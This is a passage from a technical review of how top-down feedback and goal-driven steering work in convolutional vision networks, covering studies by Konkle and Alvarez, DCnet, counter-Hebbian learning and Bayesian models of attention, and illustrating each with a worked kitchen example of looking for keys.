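The network is AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from the whole layer before. The last layer, the output layer, has one unit for each of 1,000 categories. Konkle and Alvarez added connections that run backwards across several layers at once, which they call long-range modulatory (LRM) feedback. They built three versions:

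| Version | Feedback connections |
|---|---|
| LRM1 | Output layer to layer 4, and layer 4 to layer 1 |
| LRM2 | The same, plus output layer to layer 5, and layer 5 to layer 2 |
| LRM3 | The same as LRM2, plus the first fully connected layer to layer 3 |

The first pass is an ordinary feedforward run. On the modulated pass, each layer that receives feedback computes its usual output, L(x), and combines it with a feedback signal, F:

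output = L(x) + L(x) × F

This is the same as a gain of 1 + F. An F of 0.5 boosts a unit by half, and an F of −0.5 halves its activity. The network computes F from the activity of the later layer in four steps:

1. It normalizes each value by subtracting a learned number and dividing by another.
2. It squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 with a function called tanh, then multiplies positive values by one learned scale factor and negative values by a second.
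3. It matches the size of the receiving layer. A value from the output layer has no location, so the network copies it to every position.
4. For each receiving feature map, it adds up all these values, each multiplied by a learned weight.

The weights in the last step let the unit for keys boost one feature map and suppress another. The third step makes feedback from the output layer give every position in a map the same gain, so this feedback works as feature attention and can't favour the left side of the counter over the right.

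In the kitchen example, the keys produce a response of 2 in a shine map, and the cup produces a response of 6 in a red map. Suppose the output layer's first response is 6 for "cup" and 2 for "keys". If the first step subtracts 4 and divides by 2, the values become 1 and −1, which tanh turns into 0.76 and −0.76. Suppose also that each category has a weight of 0.5 to its own feature and −0.5 to the other's, and that both scale factors are 1. F is then 0.76 for red and −0.76 for shine. Red rises from 6 to 10.6 and shine falls from 2 to 0.5, so the feedback has reinforced the network's initial classification, "cup".

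That is what the training encourages. The loss is the average of the errors on the two passes:

loss = ½ × (error on the first pass) + ½ × (error on the modulated pass)

If the probability of the correct category is 0.5 on the first pass and 0.8 on the second, the errors are 0.69 and 0.22 and the loss is 0.46. The first-pass error makes the network learn features that work without feedback, and the second-pass error makes it learn feedback that improves on them. The training included no goals, composite images or absent targets.

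All three versions classified photographs more accurately than an AlexNet trained the same way, and they did better on the modulated pass than on the first. For one photograph of a moth among leaves, the answer changed from "fig" to the correct "ringlet". The networks were also harder to fool with small pixel changes calculated to cause errors. The extra weights may explain some of the advantage over AlexNet, but even the first pass, which doesn't use the feedback connections, was slightly more accurate than AlexNet.

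### Can feedback create activity from nothing?

If L(x) is 0, the output is 0 whatever the feedback, so a goal can't make the network detect shine on a counter where nothing shines. In the 2014 digit network of Wang and colleagues, by contrast, the goal helps to reconstruct an image. They note that the system could hallucinate if something shut off the real image.

In Konkle and Alvarez's network, feedback can in principle activate a unit that the image has pushed below zero, though not one whose value is exactly zero. This is possible because the feedback acts before negative values become zero, and nothing in the formula keeps F above −1. If F is −2, the gain (1 + F) is −1, so a unit with a value of −3, which would normally stay silent, has an activity of 3.

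### Replacing the feedback with a goal

To make the network search, Konkle and Alvarez discard the feedback from its output layer and send a steering vector instead. This vector has 1,000 numbers, one per category, and typically resembles what the output layer would produce if the network had recognised the target. The feedback connections then treat the target as if it were the network's own first guess. In the kitchen example, the steering vector has 6 for "keys" and 2 for "cup":

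| Feedback from the output layer | Shine | Red |
|---|---|---|
| None (first pass) | 2 | 6 |
| The network's own | 0.5 | 10.6 |
| Steering vector for keys | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Steering vector for keys, with no keys on the counter | 0 | 1.4 |

In LRM3, the vector directly changes only layers 4 and 5, because the feedback to the first three layers starts elsewhere and still reflects the first pass. Further modulated passes carry the goal to those layers too, but they made almost no difference. This fits Lindsay and Miller's finding that attention to a category works best in late layers.

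For the main test, Konkle and Alvarez made 3,910 sets of three photographs from ten categories, such as church and parachute. They either placed the first two photographs of each set side by side or averaged them into one image, and used the third to represent an absent category. A trial counted as correct if the target was the network's top answer out of 1,000 possible answers.

Steering LRM3 with category averages raised accuracy from 24.5% to 68.9% on side-by-side images and from 5.1% to 51.8% on overlaid ones. Without steering, the same network correctly identified 82.2% of the photographs when each appeared alone. An unsteered network can name only one of the two objects, which may lower its score but can't explain accuracy as low as 5%. Steering towards faces or scenes also changed the activity of units tuned to them, much as attention does in the brain.

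### What should the goal signal contain?

Konkle and Alvarez compared four main kinds of steering vector:

- **One-hot:** 1 for the target category and 0 for the other 999.
- **Single image:** the output layer's response to the exact photograph of the target that appears in the composite.
- **Category average:** the mean response to many photographs of the category.
- **Text:** a vector predicted from the category's name.

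Their appendix gives results for all four in LRM3. Its figures for overlaid images differ slightly from those in the main text.

| Steering vector | Side by side | Overlaid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 1.6% |
| One-hot | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| Single image | 50.7% | 27.2% |
| Category average | 68.9% | 54.3% |
| Text | 70.4% | 52.7% |

The one-hot vector was nearly useless, even though it specifies the target exactly. The normalization step may explain why. In the kitchen example, a 1 for keys and a 0 for cup become −1.5 and −2, which tanh turns into −0.91 and −0.96. These are so close that F for shine is only 0.03. The connections learned to use the graded responses that real photographs produce, and a one-hot vector is very different from those.

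More surprisingly, a category average works better than the response to the exact photograph the network has to find. The network misidentifies nearly a fifth of single photographs, so some single-image vectors must point to the wrong category, but these are too few to explain why accuracy on overlaid images was only half as high with single-image vectors. The network also responds to a photograph's background and other incidental features, and averaging would mostly remove those responses.

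The text vectors came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Konkle and Alvarez trained a second model, on all 1,000 categories including the ten in the test, to convert CLIP's representation of a category name into that category's average response. Its predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.94 to the averages, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, so text predictably worked about as well as the averages. The result shows that words can select a goal the network already has, but it does not show that the network could search for something new from a description.

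Subtracting the distractor's vector from the target's had little additional effect, possibly because the learned feedback already suppresses everything except the target. Konkle and Alvarez also suggest that subtraction could help more with similar categories, such as kit fox and arctic fox.

More feedback connections didn't always help. With category averages, LRM1 reached 39.5% on side-by-side images and 25.0% on overlaid ones. LRM2 reached 74.3% and 67.4%, which was also better than LRM3. LRM2 has a second connection from the output layer, so the steering vector directly reaches two layers instead of one. The connection LRM3 adds doesn't carry the steering vector and may reinforce whatever the first pass detected, including the distractor.

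### When the signal is too strong

Konkle and Alvarez varied the strength of steering by multiplying both scale factors by a number, α (not the attention intensity in Luo and colleagues' experiments). When they steered with category averages, accuracy peaked at α = 3. On overlaid images, it fell from 53.3% at α = 3 to 35.0% at α = 5.

They don't explain the decline, but one possible reason follows from the gain formula. In the kitchen example, an α of 3 changes F for red from −0.76 to about −2.3, so the gain becomes −1.3. This removes the response to the red cup, but it also activates any unit in that map with a negative value. Strong steering could therefore fill a layer with activity that corresponds to nothing in the image. It also takes the network further from the conditions in which it learned to use its feedback.

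### Looking for something that isn't there

In the target-absent test, Konkle and Alvarez steered the network towards the category of the third photograph, such as a parachute when the image showed a dog and a church. They describe false alarms as negligible for every kind of steering vector. The appendix gives a rate of 5.8% for category averages and overlaid images.

To test whether multiplication was responsible, they trained a matching network with additive feedback, in which the output is L(x) + F. The table compares the two networks on overlaid images, with d′ and c calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

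| Feedback | α | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 3 | 53.3% | 5.8% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Additive | 3 | 62.3% | 21.2% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Multiplicative | 5 | 35.0% | 3.2% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Additive | 5 | 67.0% | 38.9% | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Additive feedback found more targets than multiplicative feedback, but it was worse at distinguishing present targets from absent ones. Raising α from 3 to 5 increased its hit rate by about 5 percentage points and its false-alarm rate by 18. With multiplicative feedback, both rates fell. This difference is expected, because an added signal can substitute for evidence missing from the image, whereas gain only scales the existing response.

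The comparison isn't quite even, because the same α need not represent the same strength in both networks. A weaker additive signal might match the multiplicative network's hit rate with a false-alarm rate below 21.2%. Multiplication still gives a higher d′ at both strengths.

Konkle and Alvarez also steered CORnet, a network in which each layer adds its previous activity to its current activity. They replaced the previous activity with stored activity for the target at every layer and time step, which raised both hits and false alarms. This result is weaker evidence against addition, because CORnet received a detailed template of the target at every layer, whereas LRM3 received a single vector.

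Addition can work well in a network trained for search from the start. In *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to report whether a cued object was present. The objects were handwritten digits with their pixels scrambled in 25 different ways, which gave 250 targets. With only 32 units in its middle layer, the network scored 94.8% when the cue set only gains, 90.9% when it set only biases, and 94.7% when it set both. The cued object was absent from half the images, so always answering yes would have scored 50%.

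In networks that learned to use both gains and biases, accuracy fell by an average of 43.0% when the gains were switched off and 3.9% when the biases were. Thorat and colleagues suggest that these networks come to rely mainly on gains because gains have larger gradients during training, so the difference may be a poor measure of what biases can do alone.

Their network learned from about 500 million cases in which the target was absent, while Konkle and Alvarez's additive network learned from none. During the additive network's training, the feedback always came from its own response to the image, which was usually related to what the image contained. It had no opportunity to learn to resist a goal that conflicted with the image. This training could explain some of its false alarms, though the multiplicative network had the same disadvantage and performed much better.

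*Modulatory feedback determines attentional object segmentation in a model of the ventral stream* describes a later network that limits the effect of an absent target in another way. The network multiplies the goal by its own first classification of the image before sending feedback, so a target that scores zero on the first pass contributes nothing to the feedback. This gives the network little help with the targets that are hardest to see, whereas a steering vector works even if the first pass missed the target.

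### Why do other multiplicative networks raise more false alarms?

Luo and colleagues also used purely multiplicative attention, but false alarms rose steadily with its intensity. Lindsay and Miller's gains had a similar effect. At the last convolutional layer, moderate gains mostly raised hits, but stronger ones caused so many false alarms that overall accuracy eventually fell.

The two studies' test images differ in how easily they can cause false alarms. Konkle and Alvarez always took the absent target from the same set of ten categories as the objects in the image. These categories look very different, so steering the network towards a parachute would boost little in a picture of a dog or a church. Luo and colleagues drew their non-target photographs from the rest of the 1,000 categories, which include many dog breeds and other look-alikes. A gain that boosts the target's features also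 boosts the features that look-alikes share with it.

The difference in training also matters. Luo and colleagues raised intensity by making errors on target images count more, so training favoured a network that answered with the target too often. Konkle and Alvarez trained their feedback with all categories weighted equally. Increasing α after training only amplifies what the feedback already does, and doesn't move the network towards accepting more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

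The signals also differ in how they enter the network. Luo and colleagues' gains act at one layer and have no upper limit. Konkle and Alvarez use tanh to limit each category's contribution to the feedback, but the sum of 1,000 contributions can still be large.

Lindsay and Miller's networks used a separate yes-or-no classifier for each target, so a false alarm only required the evidence to exceed a fixed threshold. In Konkle and Alvarez's test, by contrast, an absent category had to score higher than 999 others, including the two in the image, to cause a false alarm. Lindsay and Miller explain that attention to a feature shifts the representation of every image towards the target, which in effect lowers the threshold. When their network had to detect a grating's orientation in one quadrant, attention to the orientation lowered the criterion c more than attention to the quadrant did, but raised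 sensitivity less.

The results are therefore compatible. Konkle and Alvarez don't report how often LRM3 named the absent category without steering, but with 1,000 possible answers this would seldom happen by chance. Steering therefore probably raised the false alarm rate to 5.8%. Multiplication prevents a goal from creating evidence where there is none, but that is only one source of false alarms. Measuring the others would require steering the network towards keys and showing it forks.

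### What the feedback does without a goal

Later studies of the same network have examined its ordinary feedback, without a steering vector. In *Representational Geometry Dynamics in Networks After Long-Range Modulatory Feedback*, Kexin Luo, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) compared LRM3's responses to 30,000 photographs from 100 categories before and after two rounds of feedback. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles.

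Feedback moved photographs closer to their category's average, by a mean of 0.036. The averages themselves hardly moved, shifting by 0.012 compared with a typical distance of 0.964 between categories. Photographs also had more neighbours from their own category, which helps explain why the modulated pass is more accurate. The further a category's average moved, the more compact the category tended to become, with a correlation of 0.80.

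This pull towards the average may also be why category averages make good steering vectors, since the feedback already moves each photograph towards them. Nobody has yet tested this by repeating the measurements during steering.

The categories' averages in LRM3 are nearly at right angles to one another, so a steering vector for keys barely points towards cups. Kexin Luo, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *The Impact of Recurrent Circuitry on Emergent Orthogonal Category Structure*, asked whether feedback causes this. The average distance between categories at the output layer was 0.81 in a plain AlexNet and 0.96 in the versions with multiplicative and additive feedback. One layer earlier, the three networks were similar. Both feedback networks have the near-right-angle arrangement, so that arrangement can't explain why multiplication causes fewer false alarms than addition.

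Feedback isn't necessary for this arrangement either. ResNet-50, a feedforward network with connections that skip layers, had it, while CORnet, which has feedback within each layer, did not. Connections between distant layers, whether forward or backward, may be responsible, but the mechanism is unknown.

Feedback also changes responses in the earliest layers. In *Examining Extra-Classical Receptive Field Effects in the Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Model*, Mohammed (2025) tested the network with striped patterns of different sizes. In the first layer, feedback enlarged the area over which a pattern increased a unit's response, and it strengthened suppression from outside that area. Experiments on feedback to V1 in monkeys found a similar combination of boosting and suppression. The effect was less consistent in the second layer, where feedback boosted some feature maps and suppressed others.

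Konkle and Alvarez tested only three of the many possible arrangements of feedback, all in a small, old network. They leave open whether feedback would also make larger convolutional networks or vision transformers more accurate, though they expect it to make those networks steerable either way. They broadcast the goal to the whole image and did not try more local feedback. They also did not analyse the learned weights or separate the weights' effect from that of the normalization, so they can't yet say why the feedback works.

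## How does a network learn what feedback to send?

To help a network find keys, feedback has to strengthen shine and notched edges and weaken red, in the layers that represent those features. In Lindsay and Miller's experiments, the researchers worked out this pattern themselves from each feature map's tuning or gradient. Govindarajan, Iyer and colleagues (2024) ask what works it out inside a brain or a network in *Flexible Context-Driven Sensory Processing in Dynamical Vision Models*. Higher areas represent objects but not exactly where they are, while lower areas represent simple features at particular places. The researchers call whatever translates between the two a "modulatory homunculus", after the little man who supposedly sees from inside the head.

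Konkle and Alvarez's network learned what feedback to send as a by-product of learning to name objects in two passes. Other researchers have trained feedback using rewards, tasks that begin with a cue, and a learning rule that neurons might plausibly follow. One group instead copied the direction of connections from human anatomy and trained only their strengths.

### Rewarding better answers

Stollenga, Masci and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Networks with Internal Selective Attention through Feedback Connections*, used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and a score determines which ones it keeps. They started with a convolutional network that could already recognise small photographs, and kept its weights fixed. They then added a policy, a second network that takes an observation and produces an action. The observation consists of the average activity of each feature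 map, the activity of the layer just before the output, and the probability of each category. The action is a set of gains for the next pass over the same photograph, one gain per feature map:

a = N × softmax(θo)

where o is the observation, θ is the policy's weights and N is the number of feature maps. Softmax makes the gains positive, and multiplying by N makes them average 1. The policy can therefore boost one map only by suppressing others. In the kitchen example, suppose θo is 1.5 for shine and 0 for red. The gains are then 1.64 and 0.36, which raise the keys' activity from 2 to 3.3 and lower the cup's from 6 to 2.2.

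The policy has about a million weights. An evolution strategy searches for good ones without calculating any gradients:

1. It draws 50 candidate policies at random, using a separate bell curve for each weight.
2. Each candidate sets the gains while the network processes the same batch of photographs, five times each.
3. Each candidate gets a score based on the probability of the correct category after the last pass. Photographs that the network still misclassifies count 200 times as much as the others.
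4. The bell curves shift towards the candidates with better scores, and the cycle repeats.

The score depends on the correct label, so this method needs as much labelling as ordinary training. It also needs a lot of computation because each cycle processes every photograph in the batch about 250 times. Every step from the policy's weights to the final answer has a usable gradient, so backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients layer by layer, could have trained the policy too. Rewards would be more useful when the only available information is whether an action succeeded.

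Feedback lowered the error rate from 9.61% to 9.22% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.54% to 33.78% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. In 10,000 photographs, that is 39 fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 76 fewer on CIFAR-100. Stollenga and colleagues describe a relative improvement of 6%, but their figures for CIFAR-10 give 4%. They don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable such a small improvement is.

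The policy did learn to set gains that carry information about what a photograph seems to show. In a small version of the network, the final gains alone were enough to classify over 40% of photographs correctly, about as many as the network itself did. In one example, the network first classified a cat as a dog, then got it right on the next pass. The observation doesn't include a goal, but in principle a researcher could add one and reward the policy for finding the target.

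### Training on cued tasks

Govindarajan and colleagues trained their network, DCnet, on a task in which the goal changes from trial to trial. The network first sees an image of a cue, which is a colour, a shape or both. It then sees a scene with 3 to 10 geometric objects and has to report how many match the cue, from 0 to 5. The researchers describe the task as having a delay, but in their procedure the scene comes directly after the cue. Shape cues are always orange, so the network has to learn that an orange cube means a cube of any colour.

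DCnet has four layers of sensory units, four-fifths of them excitatory and the rest inhibitory, and a higher-order layer that sets their gains. For each sensory layer, it averages the activity of each feature map while the cue is visible, which gives a vector e. Two learned projections turn e into two more vectors, and these determine the gains, m:

r₁ = W₁e + b₁

r₂ = W₂e + b₂

m = e (r₁ ⊗ r₂)

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a matrix that contains the product of each number in r₁ with each number in r₂. Each row is a multiple of r₂, so the matrix has rank 1, the lowest possible for a matrix that isn't all zeros. This is why Govindarajan and colleagues call the modulation low-rank. In the fourth layer, which has 128 excitatory feature maps, the outer product turns 256 numbers into a matrix of 16,384 entries.

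Suppose the cue is shiny metal, which drives the shine map to 2 and the red map to 0. If r₁ is (1, 0) and r₂ is (1, 0.25), the rows of the matrix are (1, 0.25) and (0, 0). Multiplying by e gives gains of 2 for shine and 0.5 for red. When the scene appears, the network multiplies each layer's output by its gains before passing it to the next layer. Averaging removes location information, so the gains are the same everywhere in the scene. The version in the paper's appendix also applies a nonlinear function to the matrix.

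No separate training signal tells the network which gains to use. Gradient descent adjusts all of its 1.8 million weights to reduce errors in the final count, including the projections that produce the gains. After about 384,000 training trials, DCnet had these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| New scenes, colour cue | 99% |
| New scenes, shape cue | 95% |
| New scenes, colour and shape cue | 73% |
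| New scenes and new cues | 55% |
| Trained without top-down modulation | 38% |
| Guessing | 16.67% |

The new cues used blue, green and cubes, none of which had appeared in training. Even the best comparison network fell to chance on these cues, though some had many times more weights. These networks included feedforward ones that received the cue and the scene together, and a recurrent one that received them in sequence.

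The network without modulation still did better than chance. It may have kept some trace of the cue in its recurrent activity, or used the number of objects in the scene to rule out some answers, since a scene with three objects can't contain five matches.

Combinations may have been hardest because the gains apply to the whole scene. When the cue is a blue cylinder, boosting "blue" and "cylinder" also boosts blue cubes and cylinders of other colours. In one such trial, DCnet counted two blue cylinders when the scene had only one. Govindarajan and colleagues suspect that DCnet also counted either a cyan cylinder or a partly hidden blue cube.

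They then switched off the modulation in the trained network, layer by layer, by setting the gains to 1. Accuracy on colour trials depended mainly on modulation in the early layers, and accuracy on shape trials on modulation in the late ones. The modulation was similarly strong throughout the network, so measuring its strength alone would not have revealed this difference. Lindsay and Miller found that attention to object categories works best in late layers, but the DCnet results show that this need not hold for simple features. Colour is available in the early layers, whereas the network has to assemble a shape from edges first.

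DCnet only partly solves the problem that Govindarajan and colleagues pose. In their equations, each layer's gains depend on that same layer's response to the cue. A blue cue activates the units for blue, which roughly identifies the units to boost. The network doesn't have to learn which low-level features belong to an abstract goal, as it would if the cue were the word "keys". Govindarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks long-range feedback between areas. FiLM does have to learn how to translate written questions into gains on features, and like DCnet, it learns from errors in its final answers.

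The lower layers can also select what to take from above. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) divides each layer into modules that use the query-and-key operation of self-attention. Each module produces a query from its own previous state. The keys and values come from the layer below, the layer above and a vector of zeros, so a module can ignore both layers by attending to the zeros. The higher layer then doesn't have to determine which units need its information. The network is again trained only on the task error.

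When Mittal and colleagues replaced more of an image's pixels with random values, the modules gave more weight to the layer above. The network had learned to rely on context when the input was poor. This feedback is closer to expectation than to search, because it reflects the input so far and not a chosen target.

Training on the task alone doesn't guarantee sensible attention. *A3RNN* (Hiruma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box by imitating demonstrations. The top-down query comes from a recurrent network that tracks the robot's movements. The model learns by predicting the arm's next position and upcoming camera images, without object labels. In an earlier version that relied on top-down queries alone, attention sometimes settled on the edge of the picture or on empty space, which are easy to predict but useless for picking up a box. A3RNN combines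 the top-down queries with signals from conspicuous regions and penalises large jumps in attention.

### One pathway for learning and attention

Backpropagation works well in software, but it is hard to see how a brain could do it. To find how much each connection contributed to an error, the algorithm sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. In the brain, forward and feedback connections are separate, and nothing obvious keeps their strengths equal. In many theories, the brain's feedback connections therefore carry errors, which leaves them no role in attention. *Biologically-Motivated Learning Model for Instructed Visual Processing* (Abel and Ullman, 2023) proposes that the same feedback pathway both carries errors and directs attention.

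Their model pairs an ordinary bottom-up network with a top-down network of the same shape that runs in the opposite direction. Each bottom-up neuron has a partner in the top-down network, called its counter neuron. The learning rule is a variation on one that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. For a connection from neuron a to neuron b, the two rules are

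Hebbian: change in weight = η × a × b

Counter-Hebbian: change in weight = η × a × b̄

where b̄ is the activity of b's counter neuron and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. During learning, the top-down network carries the error, so b̄ represents how much b should have increased or decreased.

Suppose the shine unit has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to the output unit for keys, so that the output is 1. With η at 0.1, the rules give these changes:

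| Correct output | Error carried by b̄ | Hebbian change | Counter-Hebbian change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The Hebbian rule strengthens the connection whether the output was too low or too high. The counter-Hebbian rule moves the output towards the correct value, and makes the same changes as gradient descent on half the squared error.

Abel and Ullman prove that this equality holds in every layer under certain conditions. The weights in the two directions must match, and the bottom-up neurons must turn negative inputs into zero. The signal entering the top-down network must be the negative gradient of the loss. A counter neuron must also output zero whenever its bottom-up partner did. This matches backpropagation, which assigns no error to a bottom-up neuron that output zero, because a small change in its input would not have affected the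 network's output.

The forward and feedback weights don't have to match at the start, because the rule changes both by the same amount. Any initial difference therefore stays the same size while the weights grow. If all weights also shrink slightly at each step, the difference gradually disappears.

With an instruction, the model makes three passes for each training example:

1. **Top-down:** a code for the task, such as "left digit", enters at the top and spreads down. The counter neurons that become active select a sub-network.
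2. **Bottom-up:** the network processes the image using only the neurons whose counter neurons are active, and gives an answer.
3. **Top-down:** the error travels down through the same sub-network, and the counter-Hebbian rule changes the weights.

The selection amounts to a mask of zeros and ones. Unlike DCnet's gains, the mask can differ between neurons in the same feature map, so it can favour the left side of an image over the right.

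Abel and Ullman tested the model on images of two overlapping digits, with instructions to name the left or the right one. They also tested it on photographs of celebrities, with 40 possible instructions, such as to report whether the person was smiling or wore eyeglasses. All seven comparison methods used ordinary backpropagation.

| Method | Digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison methods | 93.5% to 94.9% | 90.2% to 91.0% |
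| Counter-Hebbian, matching initial weights | 94.2% | 89.7% |
| Counter-Hebbian, different initial weights | 88.9% | 79.3% |

With matching weights, the model performs nearly as well as the other methods. These figures come from versions with a separate output layer for each task, which could have helped distinguish the tasks. But accuracy on faces was still 89.5% with a single output layer for all 40 tasks, so the top-down selection must have been effective.

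With different initial weights, the results are much worse, especially for faces. Many of the 40 attributes are uncommon, so a model could get well over half the answers right by usually answering "no". Abel and Ullman suggest that training on many more tasks might help. They also found that noise in the weight changes did little harm if the weights matched at the start. Approximate symmetry might therefore be enough for the brain, but the model doesn't show how the brain would reach it from random connections.

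How the model learns which neurons to select is less clear than how it learns to recognise things. Each gate is either open or closed, and a tiny change in a counter neuron's activity almost never flips it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the selection is zero, so neither backpropagation nor the counter-Hebbian rule improves the selection directly. The small network that converts the task code into activity at the top doesn't learn at all.

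The sub-networks still change during training because the top-down network uses nearly the same weights as the bottom-up one, which are trained. The model largely learns to perform each task with whichever neurons the instruction selects. This works for a fixed list of tasks. In the digit experiment, about 80% of the network was unnecessary, so there was plenty of room for two overlapping sub-networks.

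The model also relies on abilities that real neurons may not have. The bottom-up neurons have to preserve their activity while the error travels down, and the counter neurons have to represent negative errors, although a firing rate can't be negative. Abel and Ullman suggest that pairs of neurons could solve the second problem, with one signalling increases and the other decreases.

### Brain-like wiring

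Even if training sets the strength of feedback, something has to determine which areas send feedback to which. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, based these connections on human anatomy. Their network has four visual areas, from V1 to the inferior temporal cortex, and three auditory ones. They estimated each area's rank in the cortical hierarchy from measurements of its upper layers, which tend to be thicker and more distinct in lower areas. By this measure, all the visual areas rank below all the auditory ones, so in the brain-like network visual areas send feedforward signals to auditory areas, which send feedback back to them.

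Feedforward signals drive a unit, whereas feedback multiplies its activity and can only raise it. In a second version, called composite feedback, the feedback also adds a weak driving signal. Tugsbayar and colleagues compared the brain-like network with one in which the connections between vision and hearing were reversed, and with three in which the directions were random. A final version, called drive-only, had no feedback. They trained all the networks with ordinary backpropagation, so the experiment tests the wiring, not a new learning method.

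The networks had to identify handwritten or spoken digits. The other sense provided the answer when the target was ambiguous and was misleading when the target was clear. In the most demanding experiment, one network learned all four tasks, and a signal indicated whether to report the image or the sound. The table gives accuracy with composite feedback.

| Target | Other sense | Brain-like | Reversed | Best random wiring |
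|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | Helpful sound | 90.9% | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| Clear image | Misleading sound | 86.4% | 28.5% | 87.4% |
| Ambiguous sound | Helpful image | 98.2% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| Clear sound | Misleading image | 89.7% | 92.5% | 92.2% |

The brain-like network was much better than the reversed one at ignoring misleading sounds, but slightly worse at ignoring misleading images. When both inputs were ambiguous and disagreed, the brain-like network answered according to the image 62% of the time, compared with 23% for the reversed network. Tugsbayar and colleagues relate this to people's well-known tendency to trust their eyes over their ears.

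However, the best of the random networks was at least as accurate on all four tasks and had nearly as strong a visual bias, at 57%. Wiring that doesn't follow human anatomy can therefore produce these results too. The materials may also have favoured a visual bias. The spoken digits were a smaller and less varied set, which made them easier to learn, and Tugsbayar and colleagues think some networks relied on them too much as a shortcut. A bias towards vision would protect a network from that mistake in this experiment, but not necessarily elsewhere.

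In the reviews published alongside the paper, one reviewer pointed out that multiplicative feedback had not improved performance. With multiplicative feedback alone, the brain-like network identified 86.8% of ambiguous images when given a helpful sound. Adding the weak driving signal raised this to 92.8%. The network with only driving feedback did about as well as the one with both, which suggests that the driving connections produced most of the improvement. The reviewers also noted that nobody had compared the network with brain recordings or tested it on larger problems.

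Tugsbayar and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that feedback changes how a network behaves, not that it improves performance or makes the network a better match to the brain. Their results support this narrower claim. For example, visual bias varied more between training runs in the drive-only network than in the brain-like network.

The experiment is less informative about how a goal produces feedback. The signal specifying whether to report the image or the sound entered a new output area that receives input from the last visual and auditory areas. The feedback between the senses carries what the other sense has detected, not what the network is supposed to report.

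### What each method needs

| | Reward | DCnet | Counter-Hebbian | Brain-like wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Category of each image | Number of matches for each cue and scene | Answer for each image and task | Digit in the target sense |
| **Processing for one answer** | 5 passes | Several steps each for cue and scene | 2 passes | 7 steps |
| **Size or hardware** | About 1 million policy weights | 1.8 million weights, 4 to 8 hours on A100 chips | One or two graphics cards | 280,000 weights |
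| **Goals in training** | None | Colours, shapes and combinations | 2 or 40 tasks | Image or sound |
| **Accuracy on new goals** | Not applicable | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |

All four methods need correct answers during training, even the one that uses a reward. DCnet and the counter-Hebbian model need the most elaborate data, because the same image must have different correct answers under different goals. Konkle and Alvarez's network needs only one label per photograph.

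The evolution strategy is the least efficient method, because each cycle yields only one score for each of 50 candidates. A gradient shows how to change every weight after one forward and one backward calculation. The counter-Hebbian model gets the same information from its own top-down network, which adds almost no parameters with matching weights. These comparisons are rough because the researchers used different networks and tasks, and none trained the same network with all four methods.

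The form of the goal limits what each network can look for. The counter-Hebbian model has a separate switch for each task, so a 41st question about faces would need a new switch and further training. Abel and Ullman mention that a representation from a language model could replace the switches, but they didn't test this. DCnet can respond to a colour that has never been used as a cue because the cue is an image, and similar images produce similar gains. But it needed a new output layer and another 32,000 training examples for each new kind of search, such as reporting whether a letter was present.

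## Can attention be explained as inference with the goal as a prior?

Rewards, cued tasks and brain-like learning rules can all train a network to send useful feedback, but they don't explain why attention takes the form it does. Bayesian theories of perception are an attempt to derive that form from the purpose of vision. In these theories, seeing means working out what in the world caused an image, and the goal is a prior, an assumption about those causes that the observer makes before looking. Attention-like effects follow from the mathematics, which was also the basis for a 2023 vision transformer that answers questions about images slightly better than an ordinary one. However, a prior represents what is likely, but people often search for things they don't expect to find.

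### Analysis by synthesis

In analysis by synthesis, a visual system interprets an image by finding the causes that best account for it. If z stands for the causes, such as objects and their positions, the system looks for the z that maximises

p(image | z) × p(z)

The first factor is the likelihood, the probability that these causes would produce this image, and the second is the prior. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability of the causes given the image.

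Suppose keys produce a certain dim, shiny outline 30% of the time and a fork produces it 60% of the time. If both objects are equally likely beforehand, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.15 for keys and 0.30 for a fork, so the best interpretation is a fork. If looking for keys raises their prior to 0.8, the products become 0.24 and 0.12. The best interpretation of the same outline is now keys, with a probability of 67%, even if the object is a fork.

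### What is where

In *What and where*, Chikkerur, Serre and colleagues (2010) built a model of attention on this principle. They assume that vision identifies and locates one object at a time, because learning the probabilities of every combination of objects and places would take far too many examples. Their model represents an object, a location and a set of features, each with its own map. A prior on location produces spatial attention, and a prior on the object or its features produces feature attention.

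With four possible locations, equal priors give each one 0.25. Attending to one location raises its prior to almost 1, which multiplies the evidence there by almost 4. A feature is either present or absent, so attention can raise its prior only from 0.5 to 1 and at most double the evidence for it. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the model then divides by a total:

response = (prior × evidence) / (sum of prior × evidence over all locations)

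This closely resembles Reynolds and Heeger's normalization formula, with the prior as the gain from attention and the evidence as the stimulus drive. Reynolds and Heeger assumed the division, whereas here it follows from the rules of probability. Chikkerur and colleagues describe the normalization model as a special case of their own, but the divisors differ. Chikkerur and colleagues' divisor covers a single feature at all locations, so shine on the keys would compete with shine on the tap but not with the red of the cup. Reynolds and Heeger's divisor covers other features too.

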